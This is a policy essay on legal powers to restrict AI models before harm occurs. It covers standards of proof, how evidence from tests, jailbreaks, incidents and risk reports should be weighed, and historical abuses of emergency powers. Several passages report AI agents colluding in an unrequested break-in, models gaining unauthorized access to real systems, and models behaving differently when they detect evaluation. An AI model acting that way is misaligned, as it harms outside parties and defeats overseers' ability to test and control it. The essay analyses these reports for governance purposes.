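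His third reason is the distinction between risk, where one can estimate probabilities, and uncertainty, where one can't. Phillips-Robins argues that this distinction is no use to policymakers. An official who declines to stop a model has bet that the expected harm is smaller than the cost of stopping it, whether or not anyone writes down a number. That is true, but a number inferred from the official's decision can't be evidence that the decision was right.

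Officials can work with a range of estimates. Suppose competent experts put p anywhere between 0.2 and 5 percent. That range includes the 0.8 percent threshold for a suspension, so the formula does not settle whether to order one. But the whole range is above the 0.13 percent threshold for the filters, so the government can justify them without deciding which expert is right.

### How sure must the authority be?

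The probability of a disaster is different from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence for that probability must be. An aircraft engineer with test data on thousands of parts may be almost certain that a worn part has a 2 percent chance of failing. Someone may claim in an anonymous letter that a plane will definitely crash, but that claim may deserve hardly any belief.

A law on preemptive restriction should keep the standard of proof separate from the probability threshold. The standard of proof should apply to facts, such as whether a jailbreak works, what the model does once jailbroken, and whether the developer can fix the weakness. The authority can then estimate the probability of disaster from the established facts. A law that required proof that disaster was more likely than not would in effect set the threshold for p at 50 percent, which is more than sixty times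 too high in the first example.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much proof a prediction of danger requires in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington, who had a long history of mental illness, was arrested after threatening his mother, and she asked a Texas court to commit him to a hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. The justices had three standards to choose from. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, in some other cases, such as deportation.

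The justices chose the middle standard. They rejected a preponderance of the evidence because the person facing confinement had much more to lose from a mistake than the state did. They also rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatry was so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet that standard. They added that doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to notice and correct a wrongful commitment. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, objects that only the criminal standard properly protects patients' liberty.

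*Addington* supports a fairly high standard for harsh orders, but its reasoning only partly applies to AI developers. A company's loss of revenue is less serious than a person's confinement, and the public may have more to lose from a mistake about AI than the developer does. The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for confining people acquitted by reason of insanity, because there was less reason to fear that the state was confining them merely for odd behavior. Similarly, a developer that has concealed test results might deserve less benefit of the doubt than one with a good record.

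*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) argues that courts and scholars have rarely thought carefully about why a standard of proof should be high or low. High stakes alone don't determine the standard, because they usually make errors in either direction worse. For decisions about future conduct, such as licenses and drug approvals, Kaplow would set the required strength of evidence by comparing the harm a prohibition prevents with the benefits it sacrifices, taking into account how many applicants would do harm. An examiner should demand more assurance of safety from someone who wants to drive trucks of hazardous chemicals than from an ordinary driver. On this view, weak evidence can justify prohibiting something that might do great damage.

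The formula can account for doubt about the evidence. If officials are only 40 percent sure that a jailbreak works, and a working jailbreak would bring a 5 percent chance of disaster, then p is 2 percent. But officials may not always estimate honestly, so a separate standard of proof is still useful. Kaplow also points out that a demanding standard makes it harder for a government to pursue its opponents, since a government can concentrate its resources on one target and may even fabricate evidence. A court can check whether a jailbreak works much more easily than it can check an official's estimate of p. And if a few days of testing would show whether the jailbreak works, officials who are only 40 percent sure have a good reason to test before they order anything lasting.

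The standard should therefore be higher for more severe measures, and not only because they cost more. They are harder to correct after a false alarm, and more useful to an official who wants to ruin a company. They may also add little protection. For example, destroying a model's weights prevents little more loss than locking them away securely.

Reasonable suspicion should be enough to demand information, since the purpose is to find out more. A suspension of a few weeks could rest on a preponderance of the evidence. An indefinite halt should require clear and convincing evidence, and destroying a model's weights should require something close to certainty.

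The decision is difficult when only a halt would prevent the harm and the evidence is still weak. If the last chance to prevent the harm is close, the authority could order a short halt under the lower standard, but it should have to meet the higher standard to extend the halt.

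## What can today's evidence about an AI system prove?

An authority deciding whether to restrict a model will rarely have proof that the model would cause a disaster. It will have test results, incident reports, the developer's own analysis and perhaps a tip from an employee or an intelligence agency. Most of this evidence is about what the model can do, and much less of it helps establish whether harm is likely or whether a restriction would prevent it.

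| Evidence | What the model can do | Whether harm is likely | Whether a restriction would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Strong if the model succeeds, weaker if it fails | Little | Only if rival models take the same tests |
| Attempts to break safeguards | Which abilities users can reach | Some, if the method is easy to use | Often points to a specific fix |
| Incidents and near misses | Strong | Strong for similar conditions | Good, once investigators know the cause |
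| The developer's risk report | Detailed, but the developer selects it | The developer's own estimate | Describes existing safeguards |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal hidden test results | Depends on what the person saw | Can show that the developer won't act by itself |
| Intelligence | May be the only source on secret projects | Can reveal plans to misuse a model | Can show how close rivals are |

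### An alarming test

In a test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators give a model a task that would be harmful in real life, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and see how far it gets. Success shows that the model has the ability, at least under those conditions, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because a more skillful tester might have got it to succeed. Tests also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's latest safety report, notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, find that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

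Bayes' rule shows how much an alarming result should change an official's mind. It combines the probability that the model was dangerous before the test (the prior), the chance that the test flags a dangerous model (the detection rate), and the chance that it flags a harmless one (the false positive rate):

P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

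Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of AI models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged models would be dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous.

That is far from proof, but it may still be high enough to justify a short suspension. A second alarm from an equally accurate test would raise the probability to about 39 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests relied on the same unrealistic task, the second alarm would add very little. More testing can also mislead an official who hears only about the failures, because a harmless model that takes ten independent tests of this kind has a 65 percent chance of failing at least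 one.

A clean result can be just as hard to interpret. With the original numbers, passing the test would lower the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But some models can recognize when they are being tested, and a dangerous model that behaves well only during tests will pass. If this cut the detection rate to 20 percent, a pass would lower the probability of danger only to about 0.9 percent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

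Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for frontier models, because there are few such models and none has caused a catastrophe from which to estimate a prior. Officials can still use the calculation to decide what to ask evaluators, starting with how often their test flags harmless models.

### A broken safeguard

Evidence from jailbreaks is easier to check, because a second team can usually find out quickly whether a method works. But a working jailbreak shows only that the safeguard is imperfect. To judge the likely harm, an authority also needs to know what help the model gives after the jailbreak, how much skill the method takes, and whether rival models give the same help. The June 2026 dispute over the jailbreak of Fable 5 was mostly about questions like these. Evidence of a jailbreak also helps an authority choose a mild remedy, because a developer that understands the method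 can often block it without withdrawing the model.

Safeguards can also fail without an attack. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the gap led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An authority that looked only for jailbreaks could easily miss such a failure.

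### Evidence from an event

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that frontier models could attack another company's systems and that they might do it without being asked. Forecasts had left both questions open. The break-in was weaker evidence about the models OpenAI sells, because the company had reduced the agents' safeguards for a test.

It also took weeks to establish what had happened. Perez notes that the initial account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. On August 26, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published reports showing that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with each other, and that more than half of them had joined the attack. By then OpenAI had announced that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026)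 reported. An authority that acted in July would have been right that something had gone badly wrong but mistaken about what it was. Early reports like these can justify a brief halt, but they are a poor basis for choosing a lasting remedy.

Testing an AI system can itself affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the model ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

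Nine in 43 is a rate, which a single incident can't provide, but it applies to a model performing a hacking task without its usual safeguards. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models detecting that they were being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they detected the evaluation, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

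The number of incidents on record also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. While assembling material for METR, it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

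In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that explanation. If the faulty setup was the whole cause, the developer should fix its tests, but the case for restricting the model is much stronger if it would have attacked systems it knew were real.

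### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez has made the most systematic attempt to find out what stops harmful AI systems. He studied 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident under rules he had fixed beforehand. They recorded whether anything had stopped the system, whether anything could have, and, if not, what was missing. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

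Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80 percent. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, platforms or other infrastructure providers cut it off in 34, and an automatic cutoff inside the system worked in 32.

Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but didn't use them. In the other 632, either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

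This pattern reverses for the systems that matter most here, which weakens the apparent case for giving authorities more power. Technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases involving AI agents, a category in which Perez includes driverless cars, and in 51 of 64 cases involving physical harms. A new legal power would do little in such cases unless someone also built a way to carry out orders issued under it.

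The study has serious limits. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raised their share considerably. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped.

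The database is also a limited guide to preemptive restriction because it covers things that went wrong or nearly did, not the harmless systems that an overcautious authority would have stopped. It therefore can't show how often a restriction would be a false alarm or supply the prior that Bayes' rule requires. It probably also misses dangers that somebody averted quietly. The study is good evidence that many harmful systems run without anyone able or willing to stop them, but it provides little evidence about which frontier model to stop before any harm occurs.

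### The developer's own account

A developer's risk report can include information that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic's August report covers dangers including misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder forms. It rates the risk as low, up from very low in the previous report.

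METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

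These doubts matter more than the agreement. If a company's methods would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating is hardly evidence. And if the main reassurance is that the models aren't capable enough, it may not extend to the next model. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

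Better access did not produce full agreement either. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law triggered by such a threshold would have to specify who decides whether a model has crossed it.

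Outsiders could not easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and arguably a safety reason too, but the redactions mean that the public has to largely trust METR's judgment.

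Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. These could be evidence that a company will stop voluntarily, which would make an order less necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had followed its framework. However, the study scored only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

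### Insiders and intelligence

Employees can supply evidence that a risk report leaves out, for example that managers hid a test result or overruled the safety staff. Such evidence is especially useful for deciding whether a milder measure would work, because a developer that hides bad results is unlikely to fix problems on its own. But an employee may know only some of the facts, or may have a grievance. General expressions of worry are less useful. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. The statement is evidence of widespread concern among people who know the technology well, but not that any particular model is dangerous.

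Intelligence reports may be the only evidence about a secret government project, a foreign laboratory or a plan to steal a model's weights, but they are also the hardest evidence to challenge. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted that he had made this up. When there is time, an authority should use such a report as a reason to inspect or test a model, and base any lasting order on the results.

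### When reporting a danger can bring a stop

If alarming findings can lead to a restriction, developers have a reason to look less hard for them. Suppose again that a test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, and that a suspension would cost the developer $2 billion. If every alarm led to a suspension, a company certain its model is harmless would still expect to lose $200 million by taking the test. It might skip the test, choose an easier one or describe the results vaguely. Giving the authority more power to act could therefore leave it with worse evidence.

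Developers sometimes disclose facts that reflect badly on them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an instance in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's hacking ability is another example. But no American statute provided for stopping a model because of such findings, so these examples do not show that companies would be equally open if such a law existed.

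Compulsory testing would stop developers from choosing not to look for problems, although they could still influence how hard the testers try. Another answer is to protect those who report problems. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. American aviation goes further, since a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

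This kind of protection works for fines but only partly for restrictions, because an authority can't promise to leave a dangerous model running just because its developer was honest. It could promise to try the mildest adequate measure first and to give the developer a chance to fix the problem. A developer that hid the same finding would get neither, so honesty would still hurt the developer, but usually less than concealment would.

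Outside access makes concealment harder. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Outside evaluators can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the agents they use internally. An authority considering an order against one developer would want to know whether the others had the same problem.

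All of this access was voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticize it harshly. Perez therefore proposes that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. Cotra thinks that producing much more concrete evidence is more urgent for now than verifying companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

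### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Scholars who share this concern about weak evidence hold different views about regulation in general. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They recommend encouraging developers to test models before release, requiring more openness about safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

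In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating makes delay more likely. They point to the tobacco industry, which for decades called for more research into whether smoking was harmful. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies control much of it and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Governments that act only on documented harms will tend to neglect new kinds of harm and those that companies don't want to study.

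The two papers agree more about what governments should do first than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also want rules that uncover evidence, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Their warning about delay is most persuasive against people who demand proof of danger before accepting even a duty to report.

The tobacco comparison is less persuasive as a reason to halt a particular developer on weak evidence. The tobacco companies tried to obscure strong evidence against them, whereas good evidence about a new model may not exist yet. An authority should treat the two situations differently. If a developer refused to run a standard test or withheld the results, the authority can reasonably assume the worst until the developer cooperates. But if the evidence is missing because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, the authority can't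 infer anything about that developer from its absence, and the same evidence is missing for all its rivals.

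## How have powers to act early been abused?

Governments have used early-action powers against political opponents for about a century. The same methods could work against a company, because they exploit the wording of a law and the choice of who applies it. Good evidence does little to prevent this abuse if the officials weighing it have already chosen their target. Powers to stop AI developers are too new to show how often this would happen.

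### Criteria that fit almost anyone

Russia passed a law against "extremist activity" in 2002. The law originally covered inciting social discord only if it involved violence or calls for violence, but a 2007 amendment removed that condition. In April 2021, Moscow's chief prosecutor asked a court to declare the organizations of Alexei Navalny, the country's best-known opposition politician, extremist. They included his Anti-Corruption Foundation, which published investigations into officials' hidden wealth, and his network of regional offices. The prosecutor accused them of destabilizing the country under cover of liberal slogans. The law did not require him to show that they had planned violence. The court granted his request in June, three months before a parliamentary election.

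Turkey's ban on parties that threatened the unity of the nation also left room for abuse. In June 1990, the chief prosecutor moved to close the United Communist Party ten days after its founding, when it had done little for a court to judge. The Constitutional Court accepted that the party did not want one class to dominate the others. It closed the party anyway, because the law banned the word "communist" in party names and because the party's program spoke of a Kurdish nation as well as a Turkish one. The program called for a peaceful solution to the Kurdish conflict, so the court in effect punished the party for raising the subject.

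Some vagueness in these laws is hard to avoid, especially because AI changes so fast. That justifies letting a regulator update the technical details, but it doesn't justify leaving the kind of harm undefined. Developers would have almost no idea how to comply with a law that let officials restrict any model that "threatens national security".

### Rivals who choose the target

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let Germany's president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public security and order, using the army if needed. On July 20, 1932, President Paul von Hindenburg and Chancellor Franz von Papen used it to take control of Prussia, by far the largest German state, from its Social Democratic-led government. Papen claimed that Prussia's ministers had lost control after deadly street fighting three days earlier. His own government had made such fighting more likely by lifting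 a ban on the Nazi storm troopers the month before.

The national leadership's takeover of Prussia in July 1932 gave it almost unlimited access to the state's institutions, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1932*, part of an online chronology of the period. These institutions included the country's largest police force, which the Nazis acquired when Hitler became chancellor six months later. The Social Democrats challenged the takeover in court, and in October the State Court ruled that the president could strip the Prussian ministers of their powers temporarily but could not remove them permanently. Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* records that the commissioners running Prussia carried on despite the ruling.

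In Turkey, the power to close political parties passed from Erdoğan's opponents to his own camp. In March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close Erdoğan's governing party, the AKP, which had won 47 percent of the vote the year before. The prosecutor accused it of undermining secularism, partly because it had tried to let women wear headscarves at universities. Six of the eleven judges voted for closure, one fewer than the constitution required, and the court instead cut half of the party's annual state funding. By 2021 Erdoğan dominated the state, and his nationalist ally Devlet Bahçeli was demanding the closure of the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party that was the third largest in parliament. A new chief prosecutor filed a case to close it in March 2021. The case was still pending in 2023, when the HDP's politicians ran for parliament under another party's name in case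 the court closed theirs.

The prosecutors in both Turkish cases were formally independent of the parties that wanted a ban. Formal independence is therefore not enough to prevent abuse if one camp can fill the prosecutor's office with people who share its views.

### Secret evidence

In the Navalny case, the authorities classified part of the file as secret, and the Moscow City Court heard the case behind closed doors. As a result, outsiders could not judge how well the evidence supported the accusation.

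The ruling affected many people who had no part in the hearing. Five days earlier, President Vladimir Putin had signed a law barring leaders of extremist organizations from running for office for five years, and others involved in them for three. The law covered involvement that predated the court's decision to call the organizations extremist. In January 2025 a court convicted three of Navalny's own lawyers of taking part in an extremist organization, because they had carried his messages out of prison.

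Governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant or keeping criminals from learning how a jailbreak works. These reasons justify withholding evidence from the public, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding it from the accused's lawyers or from independent experts with security clearance.

### Selective enforcement

Thailand's courts have often dissolved parties for breaking rules that sounded reasonable. In May 2007, a tribunal set up by the leaders of a military coup dissolved Thai Rak Thai, the party of Thaksin Shinawatra, the prime minister they had overthrown. It found that Thai Rak Thai officials had paid small parties to run in an election that the main opposition was boycotting. The tribunal barred 111 party executives from politics for five years, under a penalty the coup leaders had introduced after the offense. The same day, it cleared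 the rival Democrat Party of separate electoral charges.

Future Forward, a new party that wanted to reduce the army's power, came third in Thailand's 2019 election. The Constitutional Court dissolved it in February 2020 because it had borrowed 191 million baht, about $6 million, from its leader. The law did not expressly forbid loans, but the judges treated this one as an illegal donation. The party protested that other parties had also reported loans. Its successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in 2023 after promising to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison for each offense. The court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order and dissolved the party in August 2024. Senators chosen by the military had confirmed most of the judges.

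Selective enforcement is hard to prove because the target may have broken the rule. Thai Rak Thai's payments were a serious offense, if the tribunal was right about them. The abuse is in how officials choose whom to pursue and how harshly, which a court will miss if it looks only at the case before it. Selective enforcement would be easy to use against an AI developer because testers can find a jailbreak for most models. An official could order tests of one company's model and not of its competitors' models.

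International review has corrected some abuses, but slowly. Turkey's Constitutional Court closed five pro-Kurdish parties between 1993 and 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that all five closures violated freedom of association. These rulings came six to nine years after the closures, too late for any of the parties to return to its former position. The European Court upheld Turkey's ban on Refah, an Islamist party.

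### Temporary powers that become normal

Friedrich Ebert, Weimar Germany's first president, used Article 48 sixty-three times in 1923 and 1924, during hyperinflation and attempted uprisings. He gave up the extra powers soon after each use, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. His successor, Hindenburg, distrusted democracy and began to use the article routinely.

The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, could revoke any emergency decree by majority vote. In July 1930, it voted 256 to 193 against Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit, and President Hindenburg then issued a version of the plan as an emergency decree. Two days later, the deputies annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. According to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, Hindenburg responded by dissolving the Reichstag at Brüning's urging, and the government put the plan through by decree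 again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and only 5 in 1932. The president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. These counts come from Schneider (1953), *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, a history of the act that gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws.

An emergency law can also become a template for a more dangerous one. Schneider shows that the first draft of Hitler's Enabling Act copied almost word for word an authorization that parliament had given a democratic government in December 1923. The final version went much further and let the cabinet depart from the constitution. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hindenburg had already used Article 48 to suspend free speech, freedom of assembly and limits on police investigations. This supposedly temporary decree remained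 in effect until Germany's defeat in 1945 (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Reichstag Fire Plunges Germany into Virtual Martial Law*).

Weimar Germany's emergency decrees under Article 48 were partly a symptom of a failing democracy, since a deadlocked parliament could hardly pass a budget during the Depression. But the decrees also helped destroy the republic, because they relieved the parties of the need to compromise and made rule without parliament seem ordinary before Hitler took office.

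More recently, Viktor Orbán's government kept Hungary under successive and sometimes overlapping states of emergency from 2015, citing migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* finds that the emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis at hand.

### What the cross-country studies find

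These cases show that abuse happens, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure its frequency in several studies of states of emergency, in which a government takes on extra powers and may suspend some rights. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They used ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that surveys thousands of experts on how democratic each country is. The increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, for example, 7 in 100 would under an emergency.

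The estimate is also imprecise. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent. According to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the data contained only 54 episodes of serious decline. Coding a few cases differently could therefore change the result noticeably.

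Governments also break the rules for declaring emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. Most declarations were lawful, but a lawful emergency can still be abusive, as Hindenburg's decrees showed.

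It is also doubtful that extra powers save lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Data on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 show that more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency power, after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so it is hard to attribute the extra deaths to the use of these powers. Countries whose constitutions grant sweeping powers may also be worse governed in other ways.

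In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) tracked how 144 governments responded to Covid-19 from March to December 2020. They looked for seven kinds of abuse, including discrimination, police brutality, official disinformation and emergency measures without an end date. They did not count lockdowns or postponed elections as violations in themselves. Only 14 countries had no violations. Fifty-one imposed measures without a time limit, 29 severely weakened their legislature's oversight, and 90 committed major violations of media freedom.

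Edgell and colleagues found no overall link between these violations and reported Covid deaths, which weakens the argument that the abuses were justified because they saved lives. But the data covered only nine months, and governments that silence the press can also hide deaths, so the abuses may still have had an effect. The study also excluded ordinary lockdowns, so it doesn't show that early restrictions were useless.

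Many of the violations also ended. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) followed the same countries until June 2021. They found that the average score on an index from 0 (no violations) to 1 fell from 0.24 to 0.18 over the year, and that the number of countries with no current violations doubled from 17 to 34.

### Do emergencies cause the decline?

An economic collapse, a wave of terrorism or a coup attempt can damage democracy directly as well as lead a government to declare an emergency. Democracy could therefore decline during an emergency even if the extra powers did no harm. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may also declare an emergency as part of that plan. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development, inequality and other factors, but no study can control for a leader's intentions. The first version of their paper compared emergencies to a fever, which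 can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the country was also in an economic crisis. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* examines three ways terrorism might erode democracy: emergency powers, the growth of the state, and the corrosion of democratic politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely to do the damage.

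Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether emergency powers are enough to damage democracy, because governments don't cause these emergencies to gain power. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found no decline in democracy after natural disasters. Democracy declined only in emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, such as unrest. This suggests that the powers are most dangerous when the government has an opponent to use them against, though the unrest itself may have done the harm. An order against an AI developer would usually target an identifiable opponent, so the disaster findings are less reassuring for AI than they first appear.

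The Israel Democracy Institute studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had become less democratic. Its histories are good evidence of how leaders exploit emergencies. In Turkey, for instance, the government used emergency rule between 2016 and 2018 to purge the civil service and courts and to hold a constitutional referendum while restricting political activity. But because the study included no healthy democracies, it can't show how often emergencies lead to such abuse.

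All these studies are also about powers over a whole country. An order suspending one company's model restricts the public far less, and its abuse would probably do less damage. The findings are more relevant to a broad AI emergency law that would let the executive take control of data centers, networks or the whole industry.

### Restrictions that helped democracies survive

The best evidence that early restriction need not lead to dictatorship comes from *Defending Democracy* (2005), in which the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia compares five European countries that faced strong extremist parties between the wars. Italy and Germany became dictatorships. Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Finland all restricted extremists, and Finland remained a democracy throughout, while the other two remained democracies until foreign powers intervened.

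Capoccia gives much of the credit to mainstream parties, and not only to the restrictions. He especially credits the parties closest in outlook to the extremists, which could have gained by allying with them. In Belgium, the Catholic Party backed Van Zeeland against the Rexist leader Degrelle in 1937, and the country's cardinal told Catholics not to vote for Degrelle. In Italy and Germany, conservatives instead brought the extremists into government.

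The democracies that survived also combined repression with attempts to win extremists' supporters back. When armed members of Finland's Lapua movement gathered in 1932, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, whom the movement had helped into office, told them over the radio to go home and promised that only the leaders would be punished. Most of the men went home. Threats alone might have started the civil war the government was trying to prevent.

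Capoccia compares only five countries, too few to separate the effect of restrictions from that of the countries' other differences. He also measures success by whether democracy survived, which leaves out some of the harm restrictions did. Finland's Communists, for example, could not compete legally until 1944. Still, his study is hard to reconcile with the claim that powers to act early always end up serving the enemies of democracy.

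### What bans do to support and violence

The evidence on whether bans weaken a movement is mixed. After West Germany banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952, no other far-right party took over its following. The most similar one won only 1.1 percent of the vote in the 1953 federal election, although the economic boom was also drawing voters away from extremists. In Thailand, by contrast, the successor to the dissolved Thai Rak Thai party won the next election, and Move Forward, which succeeded the dissolved Future Forward party, won almost twice as many seats in 2023 as Future Forward had in 2019. The dissolutions did not stop Thai voters from backing the successor parties, though they may have been reacting to military rule more than to the dissolutions.

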